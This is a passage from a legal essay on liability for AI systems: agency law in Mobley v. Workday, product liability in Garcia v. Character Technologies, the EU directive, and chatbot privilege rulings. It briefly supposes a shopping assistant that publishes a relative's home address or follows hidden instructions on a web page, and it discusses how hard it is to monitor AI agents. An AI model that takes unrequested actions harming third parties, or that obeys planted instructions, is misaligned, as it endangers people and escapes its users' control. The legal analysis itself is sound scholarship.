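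The plaintiffs have a stronger case under California law. A state regulation of October 2025 defines "agent" to include any person who exercises an employer's traditional functions, even through an automated decision system. Chang counts the regulation, Lin's ruling and the plaintiffs' latest complaint as agreement among three independent drafters. But the regulators finished their text after Lin's ruling, and the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote their latest complaint after both, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds.

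### Recommendations and rubber stamps

HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024, makes software that gives recruiters recommendations to review rather than rejecting applicants itself. Lin added two of the software's features to the age claim in July 2025, over Workday's objection that they were a separate product. Chang would treat the vendor as a legal agent if recruiters nearly always follow the recommendations, because the vendor is then in effect making the decision, but not if they treat a score as one consideration among several.

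This makes a vendor's legal status depend on how carefully its customers read, which the vendor may have no way of knowing. Chang answers that vendors and employers already use contracts to settle who pays for legal claims, and that staffing firms and recruiters have operated under this kind of liability for decades. Large vendors can probably manage, but a small one might have to accept whatever terms a big employer offers.

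Chang's test would exclude a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download, since no employer has asked it to do anything. It would also exclude OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a 2025 Georgia defamation case, because the journalist who questioned ChatGPT still judged the answer himself and recognised within about ninety minutes that it was false.

### Can the law of agency discipline software?

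In *Mobley*, agency law is a way to hold a company liable. Some scholars also look to agency law for guidance on how AI agents should behave. A human legal agent must be loyal, act with care and follow the principal's instructions, and people who delegate work to software want it to do the same.

Deven Desai, a law professor, and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, argue in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025) that engineers can build much of this into the software without making it a legal person. An AI agent that books a flight or pays a bill has to go through other companies' software, and those companies can limit the requests they accept. Developers can also use value alignment, the techniques for making a system's behaviour fit people's aims and norms, to give users a better chance of stopping or correcting an action. In the kettle example, the assistant might pause before buying something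 that the shop won't take back. Desai and Riedl think such controls could make some misconduct less likely than among human legal agents, but they insist that people remain responsible for what the software does.

Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, is less confident that the usual remedies will work for AI agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) starts from the agency problem, long studied in law and economics, in which the person doing the work knows more than the person who wants it done and may have other aims. Principals usually respond with incentives, monitoring and penalties. A commission motivates an estate agent but not software, which has no use for money. Monitoring works badly when a system acts faster than anyone can follow and its reasons are hard to interpret. If the principal uses a second AI system to monitor the first, someone has to monitor the second. Penalties are no better, because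 a court cannot usefully fine or dismiss a program. Kolt therefore wants new technical and legal arrangements that would make AI agents' activity visible and settle who is liable for it.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Desai and Riedl's account is strongest where someone can state the limit in advance, such as a spending cap or a list of approved shops. Kolt worries about discretion. Nobody can write a simple check for whether a program ranked a thousand applicants fairly, and an employer who looks at one rejection at a time will not notice an unfair pattern.

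Treating the company as the legal agent answers part of Kolt's objection. Workday can lose customers and be made to pay damages, so incentives and penalties work on it as they do on any business. Employers still have difficulty monitoring it because they cannot see the scoring rules. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over data, but the plaintiffs' expert in *Mobley* did not analyse age because, according to Workday, the data produced in the case did not include ages.

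The most useful argument for the woman with the kettle is that the deployer was her legal agent. She gave it a task and could change her instructions at any time, which is more control than Workday's customers have over its scoring rules. If a court agreed, the deployer would owe her the ordinary duties of a legal agent, including a duty to follow her instructions, and she could claim the price of the stovetop kettle from it. The duty of loyalty would also forbid the deployer from secretly favouring shops that pay it a commission. *Mobley* would only partly support her, because Lin was interpreting the words "any agent" in discrimination statutes, which don't cover her purchase. The deployer would also argue that it only sold her software.

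## Garcia v. Character Technologies: when an AI system is a product

A company that argues it only sold software may also face a claim that the software was a defective product. The best-known American ruling on such a claim about AI came in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a case about a teenager's death.

### A death in Florida

Character.AI is an app where people chat with invented characters, and a language model generates the characters' replies. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and left his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five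 days later he found it, exchanged a few messages with his favourite character and killed himself.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The founders had built an earlier chatbot at Google, which later rehired them as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal. Garcia claimed strict product liability for defective design and failure to warn, negligence, deceptive trade practices and several other wrongs. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all the claims continue in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), but dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia. Because she was ruling on a motion to dismiss, Conway assumed that Garcia's account was true.

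### A mushroom guide, a flight chart and an app

Strict liability in Florida applies only to a "product". The summary of judge-made law that Florida follows gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples but does not define the term. The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that judges had traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product.

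Much of that hesitation comes from cases about words. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to pick and eat wild ones. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product, although the paper and binding are. Other courts had treated flight charts as products, but the Ninth Circuit distinguished them because a pilot uses a chart as a tool, much like a compass, whereas the encyclopedia was like a book about how to use a compass. The court added in passing that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

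Other judges relied on the same distinction to reject claims that *Dungeons & Dragons* or violent video games had led players to hurt themselves or others. Conway accepted those decisions, but also found a Florida trial ruling about the Lyft app. A Lyft driver had hit someone, who claimed the app's design had distracted the driver. The trial judge held the app was a product because the claim arose from a defect in it rather than from any idea it expressed. Conway also cited a ruling about the dating app Grindr, but it was only a recommendation, and the parties ended the case before the judge adopted it.

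Conway then divided Garcia's complaints into those about content, such as the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide, and those about design. The design complaints were that the app did not check users' ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent material, and gave its characters human habits such as stammering and saying "Uhm". In Conway's view, the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects. She therefore held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

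That line is easy to draw for an age check but much harder for a stammer, because a stammer is a design choice expressed in words. A filter that stops a character from discussing suicide is engineering, but it also determines which ideas reach the user. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, place the ruling in a wider trend. They suggest that judges compare one feature at a time with things product law already covers, such as warnings, default settings and safeguards. A plaintiff can then proceed without proving that software in general is a product.

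### Product or speech

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred the whole lawsuit because users have a right to receive the characters' words. Conway agreed that the companies could assert their users' rights, as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller do for its young male customers. She cited a 1983 appeals court decision about Blackie, a talking cat, to support her view that the chatbot had no rights of its own.

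The defendants compared the characters to computer-controlled figures in video games and to people on social media, because the Supreme Court has extended free-speech protection to both media. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* reports that Garcia compared the chatbot to a parrot that produces predicted responses without understanding them. Conway complained that the defendants had asserted these similarities without explaining them. Video games are protected because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and music. Conway turned to a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett imagined a social media company telling an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts. Barrett doubted whether any human would have made an expressive choice about a particular post. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked similar and was "not prepared to hold" at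 that stage that it was speech.

The judge was right to ask for the missing principle, but the parrot comparison does not supply one either, because a speaker's understanding matters little if the right belongs to the listener. Her two conclusions also fit together awkwardly, because she treated the characters' words as "ideas or expressions" when she defined the product but would not say that they were speech.

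The free-speech group FIRE supported an immediate appeal. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), FIRE warned that without constitutional protection, the government would have almost limitless power over what AI systems may tell people, and private litigants could force developers to remove ideas they dislike. This argument is persuasive against a claim about what a chatbot said, but much less so against a claim about a missing age check.

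News broke in January 2026 that the defendants would probably settle (Calvert, 2026, *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*). The ruling therefore remains one trial judge's assessment of the allegations in a complaint.

### Two tests for a bad design

Even under strict liability, the plaintiff must prove a defect. Some defects come from a manufacturing error in a single item, such as a cracked bottle. Claims about AI usually concern a design that every copy shares, or a missing warning.

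American courts use two tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the consumer-expectation test, jurors decide whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, they weigh the design's dangers against its benefits, including whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. California allows both tests, and under its risk-utility test, the company must justify the design once the plaintiff shows that it caused the injury. Many other states make the plaintiff prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. Florida's Supreme Court declined to require that in 2015, which helps a parent who has no access to a developer's code.

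*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself make the consumer-expectation argument about ChatGPT. Calvert reports OpenAI's response that ChatGPT had urged the boy more than 100 times to contact people he trusted or a crisis service. This response is relevant to whether ChatGPT was defective, since it suggests that safeguards existed, and to causation, which is hard to prove because suicide usually has several causes.

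A plaintiff claiming failure to warn must show that a proper warning would have made a difference. In Florida, the claim fails if the person ignored existing warnings or already knew of the danger. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the risks. The defendants replied that she had not described any habit of reading warnings or monitoring his devices. Conway found no authority that required her to describe such habits in a complaint.

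### When the software acts

Suppose the brother in the kettle example is hiding from a violent former partner, who finds his address under the product listing and breaks his arm. The leaked address alone would probably not support a product claim, but the broken arm would. The brother never used the shopping assistant, but Florida's Supreme Court extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976, in a case about a road-building machine. The person who sued Lyft was also a bystander.

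The exception for ideas should also matter less here, because the brother's complaint is about what the assistant did with his address, and it didn't persuade him of anything. The deployer could still answer that an address is information. The brother could reply that the flight charts were also information, and judges treated them as products because of how pilots relied on them.

Jurors would have little trouble applying the consumer expectations test to a shopping assistant that published a relative's address, because nobody expects it to do that. They would find it harder to say what an ordinary person expects if, for example, the assistant reads a web page containing hidden instructions written to mislead it. California's Supreme Court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that the test suits only products whose safety jurors can judge from everyday experience. Few people have much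 experience with AI agents, and some of their expectations come from the companies' advertisements.

Under the risk-utility test, the brother's lawyer could propose a filter that blocks home addresses from public text boxes, which would have little downside. The lawyer could also propose that the assistant ask for approval before posting anything, but this has a bigger downside because people use such software to avoid being interrupted. It would be much harder to argue that the developer should have trained the model differently. An expert can test whether a filter stops the same post, but can only estimate how a retrained model would have behaved.

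The user's instructions complicate the case. Suppose she had written, "Ask the shop whether it delivers to him," and pasted in the address. The deployer would blame her, but makers generally have to allow for foreseeable carelessness, such as a hurried instruction. Many states divide damages according to each person's share of fault, so the brother might recover part of his loss from the deployer and have to seek the rest from his sister or his attacker. If she had told the assistant to expose him, it would have done as instructed, and he would need to show that a safely designed assistant would have refused. The attack is a further obstacle, because a deliberate crime can break the chain of causation unless the defendant should have foreseen it.

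An injured person might also sue the model's developer. Cardozo had left open whether the wheel maker in *MacPherson* owed the driver a duty. Conway applied a Florida rule to Google under which a component's maker is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product that became defective as a result. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI had originated at Google and that Google had supplied computing power suited to the app's needs. Conway found these allegations sufficient, but said that only making similar technology public would not be. A developer that helps a deployer turn its model into a shopping assistant is therefore more exposed to liability than one that publishes a model and has no further involvement.

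### The same features, a different label

A California jury has since held two companies liable for software design without deciding whether software is a product. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the state's coordinated lawsuits over social media addiction, had dismissed the product claims in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023) but let the negligence claims continue. She wrote that applying product law would be like fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". According to the law firm Benesch, she thought the tests for a defect could not work for these platforms because people use them in such different ways that jurors would have no single product to judge.

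The first of these cases to reach a verdict was *K.G.M. v. Meta*. A 20-year-old woman said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her depression and anxiety. Kuhl instructed the jurors to ignore the content the woman saw and consider features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. Fortune (2026) reported that, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, they found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms. They awarded $3 million in compensation on 25 March 2026, then punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Kuhl refused a new trial in June, OpenClassActions reported in *Meta, YouTube Denied New Trial After $6M Addiction Verdict* (2026).

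Kuhl and Conway both separated design from content, but Kuhl applied negligence to design, while Conway also allowed strict liability. Other judges are divided too. The federal judge handling the parallel social media cases assessed each feature separately and allowed some product claims. In February 2025, a magistrate judge in the same district dismissed product claims against YouTube and TikTok, partly because the parents had not clearly identified the product or the defect, according to the law firm Dechert. A California judge in a case about Snapchat called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy". Kuhl has heard a second attempt at strict liability, this time for a child from Florida, according to Daily Journal's *Social media plaintiff's counsel make 2nd try at strict liability claim*.

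SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that Kuhl confused a platform with its output. A hammer is a product whether its owner builds a house or hangs a picture, and infinite scroll works the same way for everyone, whatever appears on the screen. This argument is persuasive for infinite scroll but less so for a language model, because people use the model for its output and much of the alleged danger lies there. An AI agent falls in between, because its permissions, spending limits and approval steps are the same for many users, but its decisions, such as which kettle to buy, are not.

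The 2026 orders in the suits against OpenAI have mostly been procedural. In February the San Francisco Superior Court consolidated twelve of the suits, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The proceeding's name, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), is not a ruling that ChatGPT is a product. Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lead lawyers in August, MLex reported in *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In April a federal judge refused to pause a separate suit, in which the plaintiff claims that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who killed someone else and then himself. That order concerned the suit's overlap with a state case, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* (2026).

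Some of the people suing OpenAI say they were harmed by someone else's use of ChatGPT. One woman says it fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him harass her. In April a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Her complaint, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (Edelson PC, 2026), combines strict product liability with negligent entrustment, a claim usually made against someone who lends a car to a driver known to be dangerous. If a jury accepted the negligent entrustment claim, OpenAI could be liable even if nothing was wrong with ChatGPT's design, just as someone who lends a car can be liable even if nothing is wrong with the car.

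Three other suits concern a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT helped or encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has replied that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT cannot be a product, Law360 reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. It has also argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans. These suits are in a Florida federal court, so a ruling could confirm or contradict Conway's approach. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in separate but largely identical complaints, which Bernard and Hendrix (2026) summarise in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

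### Legislators choose the category

American judges disagree about whether software is a product, but the European Union has settled the question by legislation. Directive 2024/2853, which replaces product liability rules from 1985, lists software as a product, including AI systems, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity. Member states must put the rules into national law by 9 December 2026, and the rules cover only products that reach the market after that date. Because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, an injured person in a country that misses the deadline would have to rely on the old national law or sue the state for being late. Judges must interpret the old law to fit the directive as far as they can.

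A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must take into account a product's ability to learn after sale. According to the recitals, a maker who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, which addresses much of Calo's worry about machines that surprise their programmers. The maker also stays responsible for defects caused by updates, or by missing safety updates, while it controls the software. This rule is useful for online assistants because their makers keep control of them after release.

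The rules on evidence may matter more in practice. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

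The brother would have a fairly strong claim under these rules if he was injured, and injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. The company would owe him full compensation even if his sister or his attacker had contributed to the injury, and it could then try to recover a share from them. He would get nothing for the leak alone, because the recitals exclude claims based only on a breach of privacy.

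The question of whether ideas can be products also arises in Europe. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of a few minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and under the new directive's recitals, information is still not a product. A claimant harmed by a chatbot's advice will have to argue that the software was defective, not just that the advice was wrong.

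In the United States, senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a federal counterpart, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product and unreasonably dangerous defects. A deployer would be liable mainly if it had substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. Companies could not make customers give up these rights through terms of service. The bill would settle whether Character.AI is a product, so lawyers would argue about its defects instead.

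### Should liability be strict?

The classic argument for strict liability comes from Roger Traynor, a California judge. In a 1944 case about a waitress injured by an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, Traynor wrote that manufacturers can anticipate hazards that the public cannot, and can insure against them and spread the cost. His court adopted strict liability in 1963. The argument applies easily to AI agents, because someone harmed by an agent can hardly find out who at the developer was careless, or whether anyone was.

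Kuhl objects that courts designed product law for other problems, and that negligence adapts better to new ones. The K.G.M. verdict partly supports her, since the plaintiff won without strict liability. But the plaintiff won after a long trial in which her lawyers had to prove that the companies had acted unreasonably. Few people with smaller injuries could afford such a trial.

Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued more broadly in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that makers of widely sold products already have good reasons to make them safe when customers can learn about dangers and regulators also set standards. They argued that liability may then add more in legal costs than it saves by preventing accidents. Neither condition is clearly met for AI agents. The brother was also never a customer, so he could not have punished the deployer by shopping elsewhere.

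Another legal scholar, Ryan Abbott, worries that strict liability will discourage automation that would save lives. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), he proposes that when a maker can show that its machine is safer than a reasonable person, judges should apply the negligence standard for a human doing the same job. Under strict liability, a company that replaces careless drivers with a better machine takes on a heavier legal burden than the drivers had. The usual reply is that a safer machine causes fewer accidents to pay for, and its maker can include that cost in the price. Abbott's proposal also requires a human standard for comparison, which exists for driving but is less obvious for a machine that places ten thousand orders an hour.

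In design cases, strict liability and negligence differ less than the word "strict" suggests, because jurors who weigh a design's risks against its benefits do much of what they would do in a negligence case. The choice matters more when jurors apply consumer expectations, when a retailer sold a product it did not design, or when a company took reasonable care and its software was still unsafe. That last situation is likely to be common with AI agents, because developers test them extensively and still cannot predict everything they will do. In such cases, strict liability seems easiest to defend when an agent's action physically injures a stranger, who got no benefit from the software and had no chance to refuse the risk.

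## Heppner and Warner: two courts, one day, opposite comparisons

On 10 February 2026, a judge in New York let prosecutors read what a fraud defendant had typed into Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The same day, a judge in Michigan refused to let an employer's lawyers see what a former employee had typed into ChatGPT. The New York judge treated the chatbot as an outsider the defendant had confided in, while the Michigan judge called it a tool. The results differ mostly because the judges were applying different rules to different facts, and less because of the comparisons they chose.

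### Two protections and how to lose them

Attorney-client privilege protects what a client and a lawyer tell each other in confidence for the purpose of legal advice. Without it, people with something to hide would not be frank with their lawyers. Because the privilege keeps relevant evidence out of court, judges read it narrowly. For example, a client who shows a friend a letter from the lawyer usually loses the privilege for that letter.

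Work-product protection covers material prepared for a lawsuit, such as a draft argument or notes on a witness. It gives each side some privacy while preparing, although an opponent who badly needs the material can sometimes get it. *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* (Mukhi, Kolodner and colleagues, 2026) explains that a party forfeits this protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary, or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands, so showing a draft argument to a friend normally does no harm. If a chatbot counts as an outsider, then, someone who confides in it may lose the privilege but keep the work-product protection.

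### Thirty-one documents

Prosecutors accuse Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he received a grand jury subpoena and learned that he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports on the defences he might raise. His lawyers had not asked him to, but he later gave them the results. In November 2025 FBI agents arrested him and seized devices holding about 31 of these documents.

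Judge Jed Rakoff ruled for the prosecution at a hearing on 10 February and explained why a week later. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) first noted that Claude is not a lawyer, which he thought was enough to defeat the claim of privilege. Some commentators had compared typing into Claude to using an online word processor. Rakoff answered that using a word processor isn't privileged in itself, and that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship".

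He also found that the exchanges were not confidential. Under the privacy policy that Claude's users accept, Anthropic collected their questions and Claude's answers, used them for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including regulators, and in connection with litigation even without a subpoena. A client's private notes for a meeting with a lawyer may be privileged, but in Rakoff's view Heppner had first shared the equivalent of such notes with Claude.

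Rakoff found it harder to decide whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice, because his lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them. But because they had not directed him to use it, Rakoff considered whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which Claude disclaims giving. When prosecutors asked whether it could give legal advice, Claude replied that it was not a lawyer and that the user should consult one.

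If the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, Rakoff added, it "might arguably be said to have functioned" like a trained professional acting as a lawyer's agent. He was citing *United States v. Kovel* (1961), in which Judge Henry Friendly held that the privilege could cover a client's talks with an accountant who worked for the client's law firm. Friendly compared the accountant to an interpreter. A program cannot be a legal agent under the Restatement, but Rakoff wrote only that Claude might have functioned like one. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) recommends that businesses set up legal chatbots as agents of counsel, but Rakoff's remark is weak support for this because it was hedged and concerned facts not before him.

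The work-product claim failed too. In the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court above Rakoff's, the doctrine covers material prepared "by or at the behest of counsel". Heppner's lawyers conceded that he had acted on his own, and that the documents had affected their strategy later but did not reflect it when he wrote them.

### A former employee and her drafts

Sohyon Warner sued her former employer, Gilbarco, for discrimination. According to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, she had a lawyer at first but was representing herself by the time Gilbarco demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit.

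Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti denied Gilbarco's request. eDiscovery Today's *Preoccupation with Plaintiff's Use of AI Needs to Abate, Court Rules* (2026) quotes the order. Patti held that Gilbarco was not entitled to the information and that the work-product doctrine would protect it anyway. Warner had not lost that protection by using ChatGPT, because she had not disclosed anything to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one. Patti added that ChatGPT and similar programs "are tools, not persons", even if they have administrators in the background. He agreed with Warner that Gilbarco's theory would destroy work-product protection almost everywhere people now draft documents.

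### How much the comparison decided

Patti could have reached the same result without the sentence about tools, because even if ChatGPT were a person, it would not be Gilbarco or anyone likely to pass Warner's drafts to Gilbarco.

Most of Rakoff's ruling would stand even if he had compared the AI to a tool, because a tool is not a lawyer either. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) argue that Heppner could not have claimed the privilege if he had printed out Google searches about fraud defences or asked a knowledgeable friend who was not a lawyer. The work-product ruling depended on who had asked for the documents, so it would have been the same if he had written them by hand.

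The comparison matters most to confidentiality, because writing a secret in a notebook doesn't disclose it to anyone. Even there, Rakoff relied on what Anthropic was free to do with the data, and wrote that he was not relying merely on Heppner's having communicated with a third-party platform. The outsider in his reasoning was therefore a company, which is a legal person.

Swapping the two litigants shows how much the outcomes depended on the rules. The federal rule for civil cases protects material prepared "by or for another party", so in a civil suit before Patti, Heppner might well have kept his documents protected even though no lawyer had asked for them. In Rakoff's court, Warner could have argued that she was her own counsel.

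### Critics and a defence

Much of the criticism of Rakoff nevertheless concerns the comparison. Elizabeth Guo, writing on the Harvard Law Review's blog, likened Claude to a notepad that a client uses to prepare for a meeting with a lawyer. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, whose company builds AI for courts, argue that Rakoff mistook a computational tool for an "interlocutor", a partner in conversation. In their view, telling an outsider a secret forfeits the privilege because that person may testify about it, have to hand it over or choose to reveal it, and Claude can do none of these things. In *A Tool-Based Framework* (2026), Quinn Emanuel, the firm that defended Heppner, also argues that courts should treat AI platforms as tools.

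Anthropic can be subpoenaed, even though Claude itself cannot. In another New York prosecution, *United States v. Kim*, the government obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to hand over a defendant's ChatGPT prompts, and in June 2026 the judge rejected his challenge to it. The government's ability to get these records doesn't quite establish Rakoff's point about confidentiality, because it can also serve a warrant on an email provider, and emails to a lawyer are still privileged.

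Curl and Kshirsagar develop this comparison with email and cloud storage. They agree with the result in *Heppner* but think Rakoff should have stopped once he found that Claude was not a lawyer. Google and Microsoft have terms much like Anthropic's, and in 2024 the Second Circuit held that Google's terms did not end a user's reasonable expectation of privacy in his emails against the government. Curl and Kshirsagar also worry that a client who uses an AI translator might lose the privilege because of a policy that few users read, while one who pays a human interpreter $50 to $150 an hour keeps it.

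The fullest defence of Rakoff's ruling is *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, by Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026). Langan is a federal judge's law clerk, and the other two were interns in the same chambers. They point out that Anthropic may train new models on what users type unless they opt out, and that researchers have extracted passages of training text from several companies' models. A model might therefore one day show a stranger a distinctive fact from someone's prompt. They admit that the risk may be tiny. It also depends on whether Heppner had opted out, which, as Mukhi and colleagues note, Rakoff did not address.

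Langan and colleagues are more convincing about work product. The Second Circuit had used the phrase "by or at the behest of counsel" for more than twenty years, and a trial judge has to follow it. Roth and Wexler, in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, reply that the federal civil and criminal rules both protect documents that parties make themselves. But the criminal rule limits what a defendant must hand over in pretrial discovery, and the FBI had seized Heppner's documents under a search warrant.

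Roth and Wexler think it is a mistake to argue about privilege in terms of "tool" and "person." When a client confides in a human helper who is not a lawyer, courts ask whether that was necessary, or at least highly useful, for getting legal help from the lawyer. The lawyer need not have suggested the helper. Judge Friendly saw no significant difference between an interpreter the lawyer sends for and one the client brings along. Under this test, a client who used a chatbot to translate her records for her lawyer might keep the privilege, but one who idly wanted a second opinion would not. Roth and Wexler concede that Heppner might still have lost.

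They also think some of Rakoff's critics confuse whether a client forfeited privilege with whether a communication was privileged in the first place. A client who confesses to his lawyer and then writes the same confession in his diary keeps the privilege for the conversation, but the police may read the diary. Similarly, showing that Heppner forfeited nothing by using Claude would not make his exchanges with Claude privileged. The necessity test seems the best of the proposals because it gives a reason why one conversation deserves secrecy and another doesn't, but it would produce many disputes about what a client needed.

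### Later rulings

Other trial judges have mostly followed Patti on work product. In *Morgan v. V2X*, decided in Colorado on 30 March 2026, another self-represented employee had used AI to prepare his case. The judge accepted that using AI "technically" discloses information to a third party, but still ruled as Patti had, reasoning that the information was highly unlikely to reach an adversary unless a court compelled disclosure. According to Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker Of Court Rulings On Legal Privilege And Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026), the employee still had to name the program he had used.

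In June, Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court expressly rejected Rakoff's reasoning, as Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports. Dorfman protected ChatGPT conversations that a non-lawyer had prepared for a lawsuit. The party claiming protection was a company, which generally cannot appear in court without a lawyer, so the protection is no longer limited to people who represent themselves. But Dorfman ordered the company to disclose which of the documents exchanged in the lawsuit it had shared with ChatGPT.

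A Kansas ruling of 2 December 2026 concerned Alan Tillman, who was defending himself against a trademark suit by Airbnb and had let OpenAI's AI agent, Codex, work in a folder that held Airbnb's confidential files. A court order required him to certify certain safeguards in writing before he submitted such files to an AI tool. Tillman argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files had stayed on his own drive. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, reports that Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland counted giving Codex access to the files as submitting them. She barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material but refused to ban AI from the whole case.

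Wieland was interpreting a court order, and privilege was not at issue, but applying her reading to privilege could have severe effects. Rakoff wrote in a footnote that Heppner had forfeited any privilege in what his lawyers told him by sharing it with Claude. Suppose the woman with the kettle gives an AI agent access to her mailbox, which contains letters from her lawyer. If giving access counts as sharing, she might lose the privilege even for letters the agent never opened. The comparison with cloud storage gives a more sensible answer, since her email provider already holds the same letters.

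### A tape recorder or an eavesdropper

Judges in California face a similar choice when a business lets another company's AI listen to its customers' calls. The state's Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 forbids outsiders to tap a call or learn its contents in transit without the consent of everyone on the line. Victims can claim $5,000 for each violation. A party to a call cannot eavesdrop on it, and a state appeal court held in 1975 that a man who tape-recorded his own call had not tapped the line. Another section of the act does restrict secret recording. But in *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), the California Supreme Court let a man sue a woman who had listened on an extension telephone at his wife's request. An AI vendor would therefore want a court to compare its product to the tape recorder rather than to the woman on the extension.

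In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had called Verizon and other companies sued Google, whose software transcribed the calls live and suggested replies to the companies' staff. Federal trial judges had already disagreed about such vendors. Some treated a vendor as an extension of its client, like a tape recorder, unless it had used the conversations for its own purposes. Others asked only whether it was able to use them that way. Judge Rita Lin, who is also handling *Mobley*, applied the second, stricter test in February 2025 and let the claim proceed. Google could train its models on the calls if the business customer gave permission, and Lin found that ability sufficient at this stage, even if Google had never used it.

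Capability matters because a tape recorder can only play a conversation back to its owner, while a company that can train its models on the conversation may have its own reasons for listening. A caller has no way of finding out what the company did with it afterwards. There is also a textual argument. The act separately forbids using what someone learned from a tapped call, so its ban on learning the contents would add very little if a vendor became an eavesdropper only by using them.

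Still, the capability test is strict, because almost any company that processes calls on its own servers could find some use for them. The act also carries criminal penalties, so vendors can invoke the rule of lenity. Later in 2025, another federal judge in California allowed a similar claim over an AI assistant that took telephone orders for Domino's. The caller in that case was talking to the software itself, so "eavesdropper" is a poor description of its maker. More suits are under way over meeting software that takes notes, and in *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits*, Ruehr advises companies to assess such products for wiretap risks.

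Rakoff and Lin both focused on what the company behind the software could do with people's words. This lets the people whose words the company collected sue in California, but it helped the government read Heppner's documents in New York. A provider that gave up any ability to use its customers' data would have a better defence in California, and its customers would have a better claim to confidentiality in New York.

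## A shopping assistant on Amazon: tool or intruder

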